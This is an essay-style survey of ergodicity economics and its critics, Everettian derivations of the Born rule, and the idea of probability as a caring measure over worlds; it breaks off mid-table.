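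Peters warns against concluding that he has justified logarithmic utility. In his view the logarithm appears because gains multiply, not because it measures satisfaction, and a different kind of repetition calls for a different function. Suppose the player wins $50 or loses $40 each round regardless of wealth. These gains add up, and the average gain per round approaches $5, so the rule is to maximise expected dollars. Someone who followed the same principle in both games would look bold in this one and timid in the earlier one. Peters suggests that people may behave differently mainly because their circumstances differ.

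Much of this is older than ergodicity economics, as Peters acknowledges. In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs argued that a gambler should stake whatever fraction of their wealth gives the highest growth rate on favorable bets. If a player stakes a fraction f of their wealth on Peters's coin, the growth rate is 0.5 × ln(1 + 0.5f) + 0.5 × ln(1 − 0.4f), which is highest at f = 0.25. Staking a quarter each time turns a ruinous game into one in which the typical player gains about 0.6% a round. At the pace Farmer imagines, one toss every thirty seconds, a thousand tosses take a little over eight hours, and the median player's wealth grows about 500-fold.

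Peters also applied the rule to the St. Petersburg lottery, which Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible stopping point adds 50 cents to the expected prize, so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $10 for a ticket. Under the growth-rate rule, somebody with $500 should pay at most about $5.50, and somebody with $500,000 at most about $10.40. Logarithmic utility again gives the same prices.

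### The economists' replies

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, deny that expected utility needs parallel universes. Whenever people decide under uncertainty, they imagine several outcomes, only one of which will happen. They need not believe that the others happen somewhere else. Doctor, Wakker and Wang suspect that Peters wants somebody to actually receive the average, either by sharing with others or by playing for a long time, but the theory doesn't require this.

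They are right about von Neumann and Morgenstern's version of the theory, in which the weighted sum only represents one person's ranking of gambles. Peters has a better case against people who treat utility as the amount of well-being in each outcome and then average it without saying why. Those people do need to give a reason for averaging, but it need not involve other universes.

The coin toss doesn't distinguish the two theories either. Suppose a player with $100 and logarithmic utility is offered a single toss. Refusing leaves a utility of ln 100, or 4.605, while accepting gives an expected utility of 0.5 × ln 150 + 0.5 × ln 60, or 4.552. The player should refuse even though there is no second round, and would pay about $5 to avoid playing. Even the square root, a less cautious utility function that the mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested before Bernoulli, narrowly favors refusing.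 With it, the expected utility of playing is 9.997, against 10 for keeping the money.

So the rule that fails in the coin example is maximising expected wealth, which Bernoulli had already abandoned. Farmer makes the related point that the opposite slopes of Peters's two curves follow from Jensen's inequality and have nothing to do with ergodicity. The inequality implies that the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation "with a new metaphysical justification".

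Peters knows that someone with logarithmic utility would refuse the coin, and gives the figure himself. His objection is that expected utility theory equally allows someone to accept it. If a player's utility is simply their wealth, they maximise expected utility by playing every round, and after enough rounds they will almost certainly have almost nothing. The title of a May 2025 post on the Ergodicity economics blog, "Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility", describes this player well. An economist can answer that the player preferred a tiny chance of an enormous fortune and never set out to maximise the utility they would end up with, which nobody can do without knowing how the coin will land. That preference is very odd, but one can criticise it without mentioning a multiverse.

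The growth-rate rule doesn't allow for different attitudes to risk. A player whose utility is −1/wealth is more cautious than one with logarithmic utility. The cautious player would stake about an eighth of their wealth on each toss instead of a quarter, accepting slower growth in exchange for smaller losses along the way. Under expected utility theory, both players are rational. If growth is the only standard, the cautious player is making a mistake, but it is hard to see what the mistake is.

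Toda (2024), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, makes a similar comparison for an investor choosing between a risky fund and a safe one. Under the growth-rate rule, the investor puts a fraction (μ − r)/σ² of their wealth in the risky fund, where μ is its expected return, σ its volatility and r the safe return. Under expected utility with a standard family of utility functions, the fraction is (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. If μ is 7%, r is 2% and σ is 20%, every investor following the growth-rate rule would borrow money to invest 125% of their wealth in the risky fund. Under expected utility, an investor with a γ of 2.5 would invest 50%.

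Toda calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience because it has produced few testable predictions. This seems too harsh, since Toda accepts that the investment formula is one such prediction. Toda's better objection is about how much a person should spend in youth, middle age and retirement. Standard economics has a method for deciding this, and Toda doubts that growth optimisation has one. Taken literally, a rule to maximise the growth of wealth would mean putting off spending for as long as possible. Doctor and his coauthors likewise point out that people want to spend more while raising children, and do not simply want to die rich.

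### A gamble offered once

Peters responds to questions about a single toss by doubting that isolated gambles exist. "Does the individual making the decision die immediately after the event?" he asks in the St. Petersburg paper. Peters and Gell-Mann call the one-shot setup "ill-conceived", because someone who loses their house on a bet cannot bet it again. They allow one exception, a player who dies right after the toss and does not believe in an afterlife, and say their methods were not developed for such cases.

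Life continues after a gamble, but that does not mean the gamble will be repeated. Suppose the player is offered the coin toss only once and then lives for T years with ordinary investments. The toss changes log wealth by +0.405 or −0.511, and so changes the average yearly growth rate by that amount divided by T. This contribution approaches zero as T increases. The long-run growth rate, taken literally, is therefore the same whether the player accepts or refuses, and whichever way the coin lands.

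To judge the toss, Peters has to place it in a series of similar ones. In the St. Petersburg paper he argues that people will face equivalent decisions again over a long enough life, and that because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, one can group these decisions and apply the rule to the group. He also states that the result does not apply if the player cannot repeat equivalent lotteries as often as desired. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) adds that human behavior evolved among individuals who made risky decisions repeatedly.

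The assumption that a choice will be repeated is reasonable for everyday investments and insurance, but not for a donor who chooses once between saving one patient and a 1% chance of saving a thousand. That donor has no more access to a thousand imaginary repetitions of the choice than to a thousand imaginary universes.

A gamble repeated only a few times can be nearly as much of a problem for Peters's growth-rate rule as one that is never repeated. Doctor and his coauthors imagine someone with $10,000 who must choose between two processes lasting three rounds. The first divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which is certain to leave less than a cent. The second multiplies wealth by 10 every round, except that each round has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power of 200,000. The second process leaves $10 million with a probability of about 0.9997, and virtually everyone would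 choose it. Its growth rate is nevertheless much lower, because the unlikely loss is so extreme. In an endless run that loss would keep happening and the growth rate would correctly describe what happens to the player's wealth, but three rounds are far too few. Logarithmic utility also wrongly favors the first process, but an economist can choose another utility function, whereas Peters is committed to the logarithm for any process that multiplies wealth.

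### Which axiom the rule breaks

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that expected utility follows from a set of axioms, so anyone who rejects it should be able to say which axiom is wrong. In his papers, Peters argues about physics and history instead, and other writers who have tried to identify the axiom for him have reached different answers.

The forum post *On The Independence Axiom*, by a supporter of ergodicity economics, holds that the approach gives up independence. The effective utility function is logarithmic for one process and linear for another, and the post takes independence to forbid this dependence on context. The post adds that such an agent is still safe from money pumps, because it chooses a plan for the whole series of bets and sticks to it.

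This does not show that the rule breaks independence. The axiom concerns mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery. For a player with a given wealth, facing gambles that all multiply it, the rule ranks lotteries by Σ pₙ ln rₙ. This is an expectation, and any ranking by an expectation satisfies independence.

Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, keeps independence, completeness, transitivity and a version of continuity, and adds an "ergodicity" axiom, under which the agent ranks processes by the long-run growth of a suitable function of wealth. On this account, ergodicity economics is expected utility theory with an extra restriction. However, Lawson's independence axiom differs from the usual one because it applies to mixtures of amounts of wealth, like those an investor creates by holding two assets, rather than to mixtures of probabilities.

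The growth-rate rule is harder to reconcile with continuity. This axiom requires some mixture of a fortune and bankruptcy to be exactly as good as a modest income. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so under the rule any chance of bankruptcy, however small, makes a gamble unacceptable, and no such mixture is as good as the modest income. Lawson avoids the conflict by assuming that no process is as bad as bankruptcy.

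Completeness is also a problem when a person must choose between gambles of different kinds. Growth in dollars per round and growth in percent per round have different units, and the rule provides no way to compare them. Peters could reply that a person's total wealth follows a single process and that one should fit the function to that process. He mentions that for financial processes the fitted function often lies between the linear and the logarithmic. With this approach, the calculation would require a model of the person's entire financial life.

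### The Copenhagen experiment

If Peters is right about why people are cautious, their caution should depend on how their gains accumulate. David Meder, Oliver Hulme and other neuroscientists in Copenhagen tested this in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019).

In each of two environments, one additive and one multiplicative, participants started with about $150 and made 312 choices between pairs of gambles with even odds. In his account of the experiment, Peters gives an example of each kind of choice. The additive one pits winning $40 or losing $30 against winning $30 or losing $20, and the multiplicative one pits gaining 100% or losing 70% against gaining 30% or losing 20%. In the multiplicative pair, the first gamble has the higher mean, +15% against +5%, but repeating it shrinks wealth by about 23% a round, while repeating the second increases wealth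 by about 2%.

The researchers fitted a utility function with one adjustable number, η, to each person's choices in each environment. Utility is linear when η is 0 and logarithmic when η is 1, and higher values mean more caution. Peters took expected utility theory to predict the same η for a person in both environments, and ergodicity economics to predict values near 0 in the additive environment and near 1 in the multiplicative one. The 18 participants made 11,232 choices. All 18 were more cautious in the multiplicative environment, and the η values clustered roughly where Peters had predicted, though they varied a good deal between people.

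Doctor and his coauthors object to the way the researchers applied expected utility. At the end of each environment, the experimenters applied only 10 of the 312 rounds, picked at random, and replaced sequences that would have left a participant with less than zero or more than about $560. An expected utility maximiser would care about the final payment, not each intermediate total. The ceiling would also remove some of the very large wins that give volatile multiplicative gambles their high mean. People also find compound growth hard to judge, so participants may have been more cautious in the multiplicative environment simply because they were less sure what their choices would lead to.

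These objections weaken the test, but they do not explain away such a consistent shift. The result is good evidence that people do not keep one fixed utility curve from round to round, though economists had known since Allais that people often violate expected utility. The result also has little bearing on the multiverse charge, because how people choose does not settle what an expectation means.

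Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), replying to Ford and Kay, maintain that ergodicity economics does make different predictions from expected utility theory, and that laboratory experiments have confirmed them. Members of the group have since run a "similar but much simpler" experiment in Brussels, described on their blog in February 2025. Others are extending the theory to games. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) gives every gamble a duration as well as payoffs and probabilities, and treats a player's search for the best response to an opponent as a choice between such gambles.

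## The many-worlds view, in which every outcome occurs on some branch

The parallel universes that Peters complains about are imaginary. A gambler lists them only to work out a mean. If the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics is right, the other outcomes of a measurement really do occur, so expected utility would have something real to average over. But a theory in which every outcome occurs doesn't obviously supply probabilities to weight the average.

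Greaves separates two problems for the atom with Born weights of 1/3 for "left" and 2/3 for "right". The incoherence problem is that both results are certain to occur, so it is unclear what, if anything, 2/3 could be the probability of. The quantitative problem is to explain why the number should be 2/3, when each result seems to occur exactly once, which suggests 1/2 if it suggests any number.

The many-worlds view needs probabilities, or weights, for its branches. It predicts a branch with exactly the frequencies physicists observe, but, as Greaves points out, it also predicts branches with every other set of frequencies. Without weights, it implies little more than that anything is possible, and no experiment could give anyone a reason to believe it. Believers would also not know how to act, since every choice they make affects many later selves at once.

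### Rewards on branches

Deutsch's version of Savage's theory, in which branches take the place of states, was an attempt to solve both problems. The agent chooses between acts that each assign a reward to every branch. Greaves gives an example of such a choice. Someone who hates olives can sign a form before a measurement. If they sign, their later self on one branch will be force-fed olives and their later self on the other will get chocolate. If they don't sign, nobody is fed. With the atom as the measured system and some illustrative utilities, the choice looks like this:

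| | "Left" branch (Born weight 1/3) | "Right" branch (Born weight 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | olives: −1 | chocolate: 1 |
| Don't sign | nothing: 0 | nothing: 0 |

The table has the same form as the umbrella table, except that the branches in both columns will exist. With the Born weights, signing has an expected utility of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so the olive-hater should sign. If the two branches count equally, signing has an expected utility of 0 and is no better than refusing.

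Savage's theorem leaves the choice of weights to the agent, so two reasonable people can have different credences in rain. But Deutsch, and later David Wallace, argued that people who know the quantum state must use the Born weights if their preferences obey certain axioms, though they can still differ in which outcomes they value.

### Swapping the prize

Wallace's *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009) gives a detailed version of the argument. It begins with two acts. Both measure an atom, but act A pays a prize on the "left" branch and act B pays the same prize on the "right" branch. If the amplitudes for left and right are α and β, the acts produce these states:

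A: α (left, prize) + β (right, no prize)

B: α (left, no prize) + β (right, prize)

Each term is a branch, with its amplitude in front. Now suppose that the agent's later selves throw away the apparatus and keep no record of where the atom was. Only the prizes then distinguish the branches:

A, erased: α (prize) + β (no prize)

B, erased: β (prize) + α (no prize)

If α and β are equal, these two lines describe the same physical state, and an agent who cares about what physically exists has no reason to prefer either. If the agent also doesn't mind losing a useless record, they must have been indifferent between A and B from the start. An agent who maximises expected utility must therefore give each branch a weight of 1/2, because any other pair of weights would favour one of the acts.

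The harder case has unequal weights. Let act C pay the prize on the "right" branch of the original atom:

C: √(1/3) (left, no prize) + √(2/3) (right, prize)

Suppose that the self who wins the prize then measures a second particle, which has two equally weighted results, "up" and "down", and no effect on the prize. Amplitudes multiply, and √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3), so the result is

C, split: √(1/3) (left, no prize) + √(1/3) (right and up, prize) + √(1/3) (right and down, prize).

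There are now three branches of equal weight, and two of them have the prize. Act D produces the same arrangement directly, by measuring a system with three equally weighted results and giving the prize on two of them. Once the later selves have erased their records, C and D leave the same physical state, so the agent must be indifferent between them. In D, the swapping argument applies to any pair of branches, so each counts for 1/3 and the prize has a total weight of 2/3. Since C is as good as D, the "right" branch in C must also count for 2/3.

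Wallace generalises this to any two acts that give the same total weight to each reward. An agent who obeys the axioms must be indifferent between them, however many branches each act creates. He also proves that, when there are only two possible rewards, the agent must prefer the act that gives more weight to the better one.

The rest of the proof follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction of utilities, with measurements in place of lotteries. It replaces each intermediate reward with an equally good measurement that yields either the best reward or the worst. Any act then reduces to one with only those two possible rewards, and the weight of the best reward is the act's expected utility. Wallace justifies these replacements with an axiom about agreement between an agent's present and future selves, where von Neumann and Morgenstern used the independence axiom.

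### Wallace's axioms

That axiom is diachronic consistency, one of several conditions that Wallace places on a rational agent's preferences.

| Axiom | In words | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The agent can rank all the available acts in a single order. | Joins the separate indifferences into a chain from A to B. |
| Diachronic consistency | If the later selves on every branch would prefer one way of continuing, the agent prefers it now. | Carries the later selves' indifference back to the original choice. |
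| Branching indifference | A measurement that changes nobody's reward makes things neither better nor worse. | Allows later selves to split branches and erase records. |
| State supervenience | Preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts produce. | Makes the erased versions of A and B equally good. |
| Continuity | A preference survives small enough changes to the acts. | Excludes infinitely large and infinitely small differences in value. |

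Wallace also assumes that certain acts are always available, such as erasing a record or making a measurement with any chosen set of weights.

Ordering appears in every version of the theory, and continuity matters only for extreme cases and for acts with infinitely many rewards. The combination of diachronic consistency, branching indifference and state supervenience singles out the Born weights.

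Wallace defends branching indifference on practical grounds. Agents branch trillions of times a second, though he adds that any such count is arbitrary. Most of this branching probably comes from chaotic processes that nobody controls, so a person who minded branching itself could never act on that preference.

He defends diachronic consistency on the grounds that carrying out a decision takes time. Someone who tells a friend to refuse them a third glass of wine is in conflict with their own later self, but people can cope with occasional conflicts like this. If such conflicts arose at every branching, no one could keep to a plan long enough to carry it out.

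The philosopher David Albert devised a counterexample to the claim that a rational agent must use the Born weights. His rule has an agent multiply each branch's Born weight by their own body mass on that branch, on the joking ground that there is more of them where they are fatter. The agent does not care about dieting as such, but wants their lucky later selves to overeat and their unlucky ones to lose weight. The later selves have no reason to cooperate, so the agent would have to hire minders to force them. Wallace concludes that the rule is irrational because it violates diachronic consistency.

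Adam Elga proposed a more serious counterexample. A student prefers physics to history, but would most like to study physics on some branches and history on others. Wallace asks why the student on a history branch wouldn't switch to physics, since switching would not hurt the selves already studying it. If the student would switch, their preferences are inconsistent over time. If they wouldn't, studying history because a measurement selected it is a different and better reward for them than simply studying history, and the theorem applies once the utilities reflect this.

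This reply works, but if any concern about other branches can go into the description of a reward, the theorem excludes fewer preferences than it seems to. Wallace accepts that decision theory could not get started if the value of every reward depended on how it came about, and adds that the same is true in a single world.

### Uncertainty or care

Even if the proof succeeds, it doesn't explain what the weights measure. Suppose Alice is about to measure the atom and knows that she will branch. According to Greaves, the philosopher Simon Saunders argued in 1998 that Alice should still feel uncertain. He reasoned that she can't expect oblivion, since having two survivors is not death, and can't expect to see both results, since nobody will have that experience. He thought the only remaining option was to expect to see one result without knowing which. Wallace also relied on this "subjective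 uncertainty" in his early papers.

Greaves replies that Alice can expect to see "left" and also expect to see "right", without expecting to see both together. To be uncertain, she would have to be ignorant of some fact, and there is no fact about which later observer is the only real Alice. Asking which one she will become falsely presupposes such a fact, like asking for the exact location of an electron that doesn't have one. On this account, Alice knows everything relevant before she measures.

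Uncertainty can appear after the measurement. If each later Alice keeps her eyes shut for a moment, she doesn't know which branch she is on. One could argue that the earlier Alice should plan to accept whatever bets the later Alice would accept at that point. Greaves thinks this argument works but gets the explanation backwards. In her view, Alice signs the form because she cares about her later selves and what they will eat, whether or not they are briefly unsure which branch they are on.

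Price raises another difficulty for subjective uncertainty. Ordinary decision theory covers choices about events that the chooser won't live to see, such as a deathbed decision about a child's future. Someone who won't survive can't be uncertain about which later observer they will become, but they can still have preferences about what happens on each branch.

Greaves instead treats the weights as a caring measure, which represents how much Alice cares about what happens on each branch. Greaves starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that people care about their futures because later persons will have the right psychological and causal connections to their present selves. If several later persons have those connections, Alice has reason to care about all of them. In ordinary decision theory, she considers several possible successors because she doesn't know which will be real, but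 with branching she considers them all because they will all be real.

Parfit's view doesn't settle how much Alice should care about each successor. The theorem is meant to settle this, but Greaves argues that giving up uncertainty makes it less persuasive. Deutsch's original proof assumed that an agent doesn't mind how a device measures the atom, as long as it measures the right quantity. This is hard to deny if the agent is only waiting to learn a result. But one device may create two branches while another, measuring the same quantity, creates hundreds, and someone who cares about all their successors might reasonably care how many there are. Wallace's 2009 proof derives Deutsch's assumption from other axioms, but one of these is branching indifference, which is open to the same doubt.

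Greaves therefore accepts as basic that a rational person cares about branches in proportion to their Born weights. She thinks this is no worse than accepting, without further argument, that people should care about their own futures. Papineau had made a similar comparison with ordinary probability.

Defenders of the caring measure also have to explain how experiments can support the many-worlds view. Greaves suggests that Alice's degree of care for the "right" branches fixes the odds at which she would bet on "right", just as a credence would. If she then revised her opinion of the theory in any way other than the standard Bayesian one, a bookmaker could offer her a series of bets that would lose her money on every branch. Greaves admits that this argument doesn't work against somebody who ignores the result and keeps their old opinion.

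### Giving every branch the same weight

The most obvious alternative to the Born rule is to count branches. All the later observers are equally real, and none of them can feel their Born weight, so each might seem to deserve the same consideration. Someone who counts branches can accept the swapping argument for equal amplitudes, but will object to the step where the winning self splits in two, because they think the extra successor makes a difference.

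Wallace replies that counting branches leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose a measurement has two results, one of which brings a prize of utility r. There are two branches, so a branch counter values the bet at r/2. If the winner then makes another two-way measurement that doesn't affect the prize, there are three branches, two of them with the prize, and the value rises to 2r/3. A branch counter would therefore pay in advance to have the winner make the second measurement, even though the winner will see no benefit in it.

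A revised rule avoids this by dividing the weight equally at each branching. The winner's half then splits into two quarters, so the prize keeps a total weight of 1/2. But Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, objects that this rule still conflicts with the Born rule and would permit faster-than-light signals.

A more basic objection is that there may be no definite number of branches to count, partly because the number depends on how finely one describes them. Greaves adds that decoherence, the process that stops branches from interfering with each other, defines them only approximately. A slightly different way of dividing up the quantum state can greatly change the number of branches with a given result while leaving their total weight the same. Much branching is also continuous.

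Counting branches would also make the many-worlds view conflict with the experiments that support quantum mechanics. Sebens and Carroll (2014) show in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* that if an observer should think it equally likely that they are any of their copies, the theory's predictions differ from those of textbook quantum mechanics. They take this as a reason to doubt that the principle of treating copies equally applies to quantum branching, though a critic could equally take it as a reason to doubt many worlds.

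Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, sides with the critic and proposes a new rule, that observers should count the branches that fit their evidence at the time they look at the result. Suppose a second measurement follows the first only if the first comes out "up". An observer who looks after the first measurement has one "up" branch and one "down" branch to count, so their credence in "up" should be 1/2. An observer who keeps their eyes shut until both measurements are over has two branches on which the first result was "up" and one on which it was "down", so their credence that the first result was "up" should be 2/3.

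Khawaja's main argument is that credences should be accurate, and accuracy matters most when people look, because that is when they test their theories. Suppose the observer with closed eyes has credence c in "up", and the error on each branch is the squared distance between the observer's credences and the truth. The error is 2(1 − c)² on each of the two "up" branches and 2c² on the "down" branch. The total, 4(1 − c)² + 2c², is smallest when c is 2/3, as Khawaja's rule requires.

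However, this total counts the error on every branch equally. If we weight each branch's error by its Born weight instead, the same calculation yields the Born probability. We can't use accuracy to choose between the rules until we know how to add it up across branches, which is very close to the original question. The dependence on when people look is also awkward, since a bettor could improve the odds on a past measurement by keeping their eyes shut during the next one.

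Khawaja also argues that vagueness in the number of branches doesn't make counting incoherent. If he is right, defenders of the Born rule lose their quickest answer to branch counting, though Wallace's charge of inconsistency would remain. Saunders has tried to reconcile branch counting with the Born rule. In *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022), he accepts that the old count is meaningless for realistic measurements, but uses decoherence theory to define a different count whose ratios agree with the rule. Khawaja disputes that this reconciliation succeeds.

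### Price's objection to the axioms

Price denies that anyone must care about branches in proportion to their Born weights. He thinks the proof seems to show that they must only because its axioms already treat branching like uncertainty.

His clearest example comes from Wallace's 2007 version of the proof, whose axioms concern how likely events are. One of them, Dominance, implies that adding outcomes to an event makes it more likely, unless those outcomes are certain not to happen. This is obviously true if only one outcome will occur. But if "left" and "right" will both occur, "left" is already certain, so adding "right" can't make the event more likely. Someone who doubts that likelihood has any meaning here will therefore reject the axiom. Price concludes that Wallace assumed a notion of uncertainty rather than deriving one.

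The 2009 axioms concern only preferences, so this criticism doesn't directly apply to them. But a similar problem arises for diachronic consistency, which lets an agent evaluate a branching future one branch at a time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could defend independence by pointing out that the alternatives in a lottery never occur together, so one can't make another better or worse. Branches do occur together, so what happens on one could affect how much an agent values what happens on another. Alice might care about how her successors' lives compare, for example.

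Price makes the general point that people can have preferences about anything that exists, including the whole branching wave function, which the many-worlds view adds to the world. Maximising expected utility with Born weights is one way of ranking whole wave functions. Someone who already ranks them differently, perhaps out of concern for fairness between branches, isn't making a mistake in reasoning.

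Wallace answers that his axioms allow much of what Price wants. An agent who is horrified by suffering on any branch can give suffering a very low utility. Only an agent who refuses to accept any suffering, however small the weight of the branch, violates continuity. Wallace says one could extend the theorem even to that case by allowing infinite utilities.

That deals with agents who think some outcomes are terrible, but not with agents who care about the pattern of outcomes across branches, unless each reward includes a description of the other branches. Wallace also argues that agents who disagree with their later selves could not carry out any plans, which is a serious reason to want diachronic consistency. But this differs from the reason that supports independence in a single world, so a person could accept expected utility for ordinary gambles and still hesitate to accept it for branching.

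### Whether the Born rule can be had at all

Emily Adlam and Jacob Barandes go further in *Against Many Worlds*. They argue that a defender can obtain the Born rule only by postulating it, deducing it or inferring it from experience, and that all three routes fail.

They say one can't simply postulate the rule, because the basic laws of the many-worlds view describe only a wave function and how it changes. Branches and observers emerge from these laws, and one can't add a basic law about emergent things. It would be like deriving the existence of chairs from chemistry and then adding a basic law that all chairs are yellow.

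The rule can't be deduced because no argument can reach a conclusion about probability from premises that don't involve probability. Adlam and Barandes compare branches to marbles in a jar. If 43 out of 100 marbles are red, then 43% is a fraction, and it becomes a probability only when somebody draws a marble at random, but nothing draws a branch at random. They reject arguments from symmetry for the same reason. A dartboard looks the same however one turns it, but we can't infer from this where a dart will land unless we know something about how people throw, and a branching universe has nothing that corresponds to the throw.

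Adlam and Barandes object specifically to the decision-theoretic proof, arguing that nobody can explain why one should be rational in Wallace's sense. Defenders of the proof cannot give the natural explanation, that rational people are more likely to succeed, because "likely" has no meaning until the proof is complete. Some branches will contain people who break every axiom and prosper. Adlam and Barandes call them Costanza agents, after the character in the television comedy *Seinfeld* who does well by doing the opposite of what seems sensible.

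Wallace had already considered the related complaint that some of an agent's successors are sure to be misled by their evidence. Suppose the British government says that it watches one person in ten million, and sceptics suspect that it watches tens of thousands. Anyone who finds that they are being watched should conclude that the government is probably lying, even though, if it were telling the truth, the five or six people it watched would all be wrong. The example shows that a good policy can be certain to mislead somebody. But the policy is good only if we may neglect the few people it misleads, so the example doesn't answer Adlam and Barandes, who ask why we may neglect branches with low Born weights.

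The same issue arises in explaining how branches form. Decoherence makes the interference between branches very small, and physicists then ignore it, which may seem to assume that small amplitudes mean low probabilities. Franklin (2023), in *Incoherent?*, argues that it doesn't. His example is Saturn's moon Hyperion, for which decoherence predicts a definite though chaotic orbit, a prediction that can be tested without treating amplitudes as probabilities. If Franklin is right, defenders of many worlds can explain branching without circularity, but they still need to explain the weights. He shares other philosophers' doubts about Wallace's explanation of them.

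Adlam and Barandes argue that past success with the Born rule gives an observer no reason to expect future success, because every possible series of future results follows every series of past ones. They add that only very rare branches conform to the rule throughout.

Baxter takes the first of these routes and postulates the rule. He distinguishes three claims: that a record of "right" exists somewhere, that the observer has a record of "right", and that the observer's future record will be "right". With collapse, these are all true or all false together. With branching, the first is certain, but each later observer has only one record. Baxter's probabilities concern those individual records. For the atom, the later observers are O(left) and O(right), and a variable X gives the record that each of them has. The postulate is

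Pr(X = i) = |cᵢ|²,

where cᵢ is the amplitude of the branch with record i. So Pr(X = right) is 2/3, even though both observers exist.

He agrees with Adlam and Barandes that a fraction of marbles is not yet a probability, and says the postulate supplies what is missing. A random draw would not supply the numbers either, because a process that picks one result could pick it with any probabilities. The yellow chairs are different because the underlying physics already fixes a chair's color, so stipulating a color could conflict with the physics. The postulate changes nothing physical and is only an interpretation of weights that the quantum state already has.

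Baxter's best reply is that sequences that fit the Born rule are rare only if one counts each sequence equally, and Adlam and Barandes have not shown that anyone should. If a measurement whose results, A and B, have Born weights of 0.9 and 0.1 is repeated 100 times, only about one in four trillion of the possible sequences contains between 85 and 95 A's, but together these sequences have about 94% of the Born weight. Given the postulate, an observer should expect results that fit the Born rule, and can test the rule by comparing the probability it gives to their own records with the probabilities that rival rules give.

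This shows that the postulate can be consistently added to the many-worlds view, and that experiments can then test the view. It doesn't refute the thought behind the marbles, that a probability must concern something that might not happen. Baxter is right that his critics assume this, but he assumes the opposite. His postulate assigns a probability of 2/3 to a future record of "right", but it doesn't give someone deciding whether to sign the olive form a reason to choose by expected utility, which Wallace's theorem was meant to help provide. Like anyone else, they would have to find that reason in axioms about preference or in the idea that probabilities are guides to action.

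### What branching adds to the proof

Wallace says the considerations that compel the agent in his theorem are "not different in kind to those which apply in single-universe decision making". He takes ordering, consistency over time and continuity from the general theory of rational choice and applies them to branches. He also uses branching indifference and state supervenience, which he adapts to the quantum case. The wave function doesn't commit anyone to these conditions.

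According to Wallace, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a branching universe is deterministic, so an agent who knows the quantum state chooses between complete futures with no uncertainty about any of them. The usual theory of choice under certainty requires only that preferences be transitive. Someone could meet that requirement without averaging anything, for example by ranking branching futures entirely by the worst branch on which a later self survives. Wallace replies that even choice under certainty requires consistency over time and indifference between different descriptions of the same state. He may well be right, but he is adding principles of rationality to the physics.

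Branching does provide a way to fix the weights given to outcomes. People have long thought that each face of a die has a probability of 1/6 because the die is symmetrical. But in a single deterministic world, something about the throw must break the symmetry for the die to land on one face rather than another, so one needs a probability for each way of throwing it. When every result occurs, nothing has to break the symmetry, and Wallace can use the symmetry to derive the weights. He knew of no similar result outside a branching universe, though the philosopher Jeremy Steeger has since offered a one-world version. Using the weights to average utilities still depends on diachronic consistency, just as it depends on independence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof.

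## Probability as how much one cares about each possible world

On the many-worlds view, the outcomes that really occur are those that quantum physics puts on some branch. Some writers believe that much more exists. The philosopher David Lewis held that every way a world could be is a way that some world is. He took these worlds to be universes of the same kind as ours, as deRosset (2011) explains in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, a commentary on Lewis's 1986 book of the same name. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed a similar multiverse containing every mathematical structure.

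If all these worlds exist, it will rain on the walker in some of them and stay dry in others, so the walker's probability of 0.6 needs a new meaning. One option is to extend Greaves's caring measure from quantum branches to all possible worlds. But quantum physics supplies the Born weights for branches, and possible worlds have no comparable weights.

### Dai's four readings

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2009) starts from the idea that probabilities are weights on possible histories of the world, and considers four accounts of what the weights mean. Dai had held or considered each at some point and has objections to all four.

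| What exists | What a probability measures | Dai's objections |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | Belief about which world is real | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real. Most possible worlds have no life, so we would be very lucky to exist. |
| All possible worlds | Belief about which world one is in | Before any observation, there is no reason to favor one world over another, but the weights can't all be equal. |
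| All possible worlds, to different degrees | How real each world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about what makes them so. |
| All possible worlds | How much one cares about each world | The weights are still arbitrary, though perhaps values are allowed to be. If they aren't, ethics has gained another hard problem. |

The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many worlds. Any equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero.

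The recurring objection in the table is that the weights are arbitrary. An agent's weights before any observation should represent complete ignorance, yet any particular set of weights contains information. Dai's example is the universal distribution, which treats the history of the world as the output of an idealised computer running a random string of bits. An n-bit program has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of coming up, so worlds with short programs get most of the weight. But a program's length depends on the computer's programming language, which somebody has to choose. Evolution may have built useful expectations into our genes. Dai thinks this only moves the problem back, because we can trust those expectations only if evolution worked roughly like learning from evidence, and such learning also needs a starting point.

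Dai leans toward the fourth reading because it best accommodates arbitrariness. This is a fairly weak reason to give up the first. Savage also allowed reasonable people to start with different credences, and he needed only one real world. Someone who can accept arbitrary values can probably accept arbitrary starting beliefs too.

### Nine times the concern

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who defended a version of the fourth reading in 2014, gives the example of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. He says he cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads as about those in which it lands tails. This means that he would rather have a dollar in the heads futures than in the tails futures, not that he wants the coin to land heads.

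Nobody could detect the difference between this attitude and an ordinary belief by watching him bet. Here are three bets, with payoffs in units of utility:

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Credences 0.9 and 0.1 | Credences 0.5 and 0.5, heads utilities multiplied by nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
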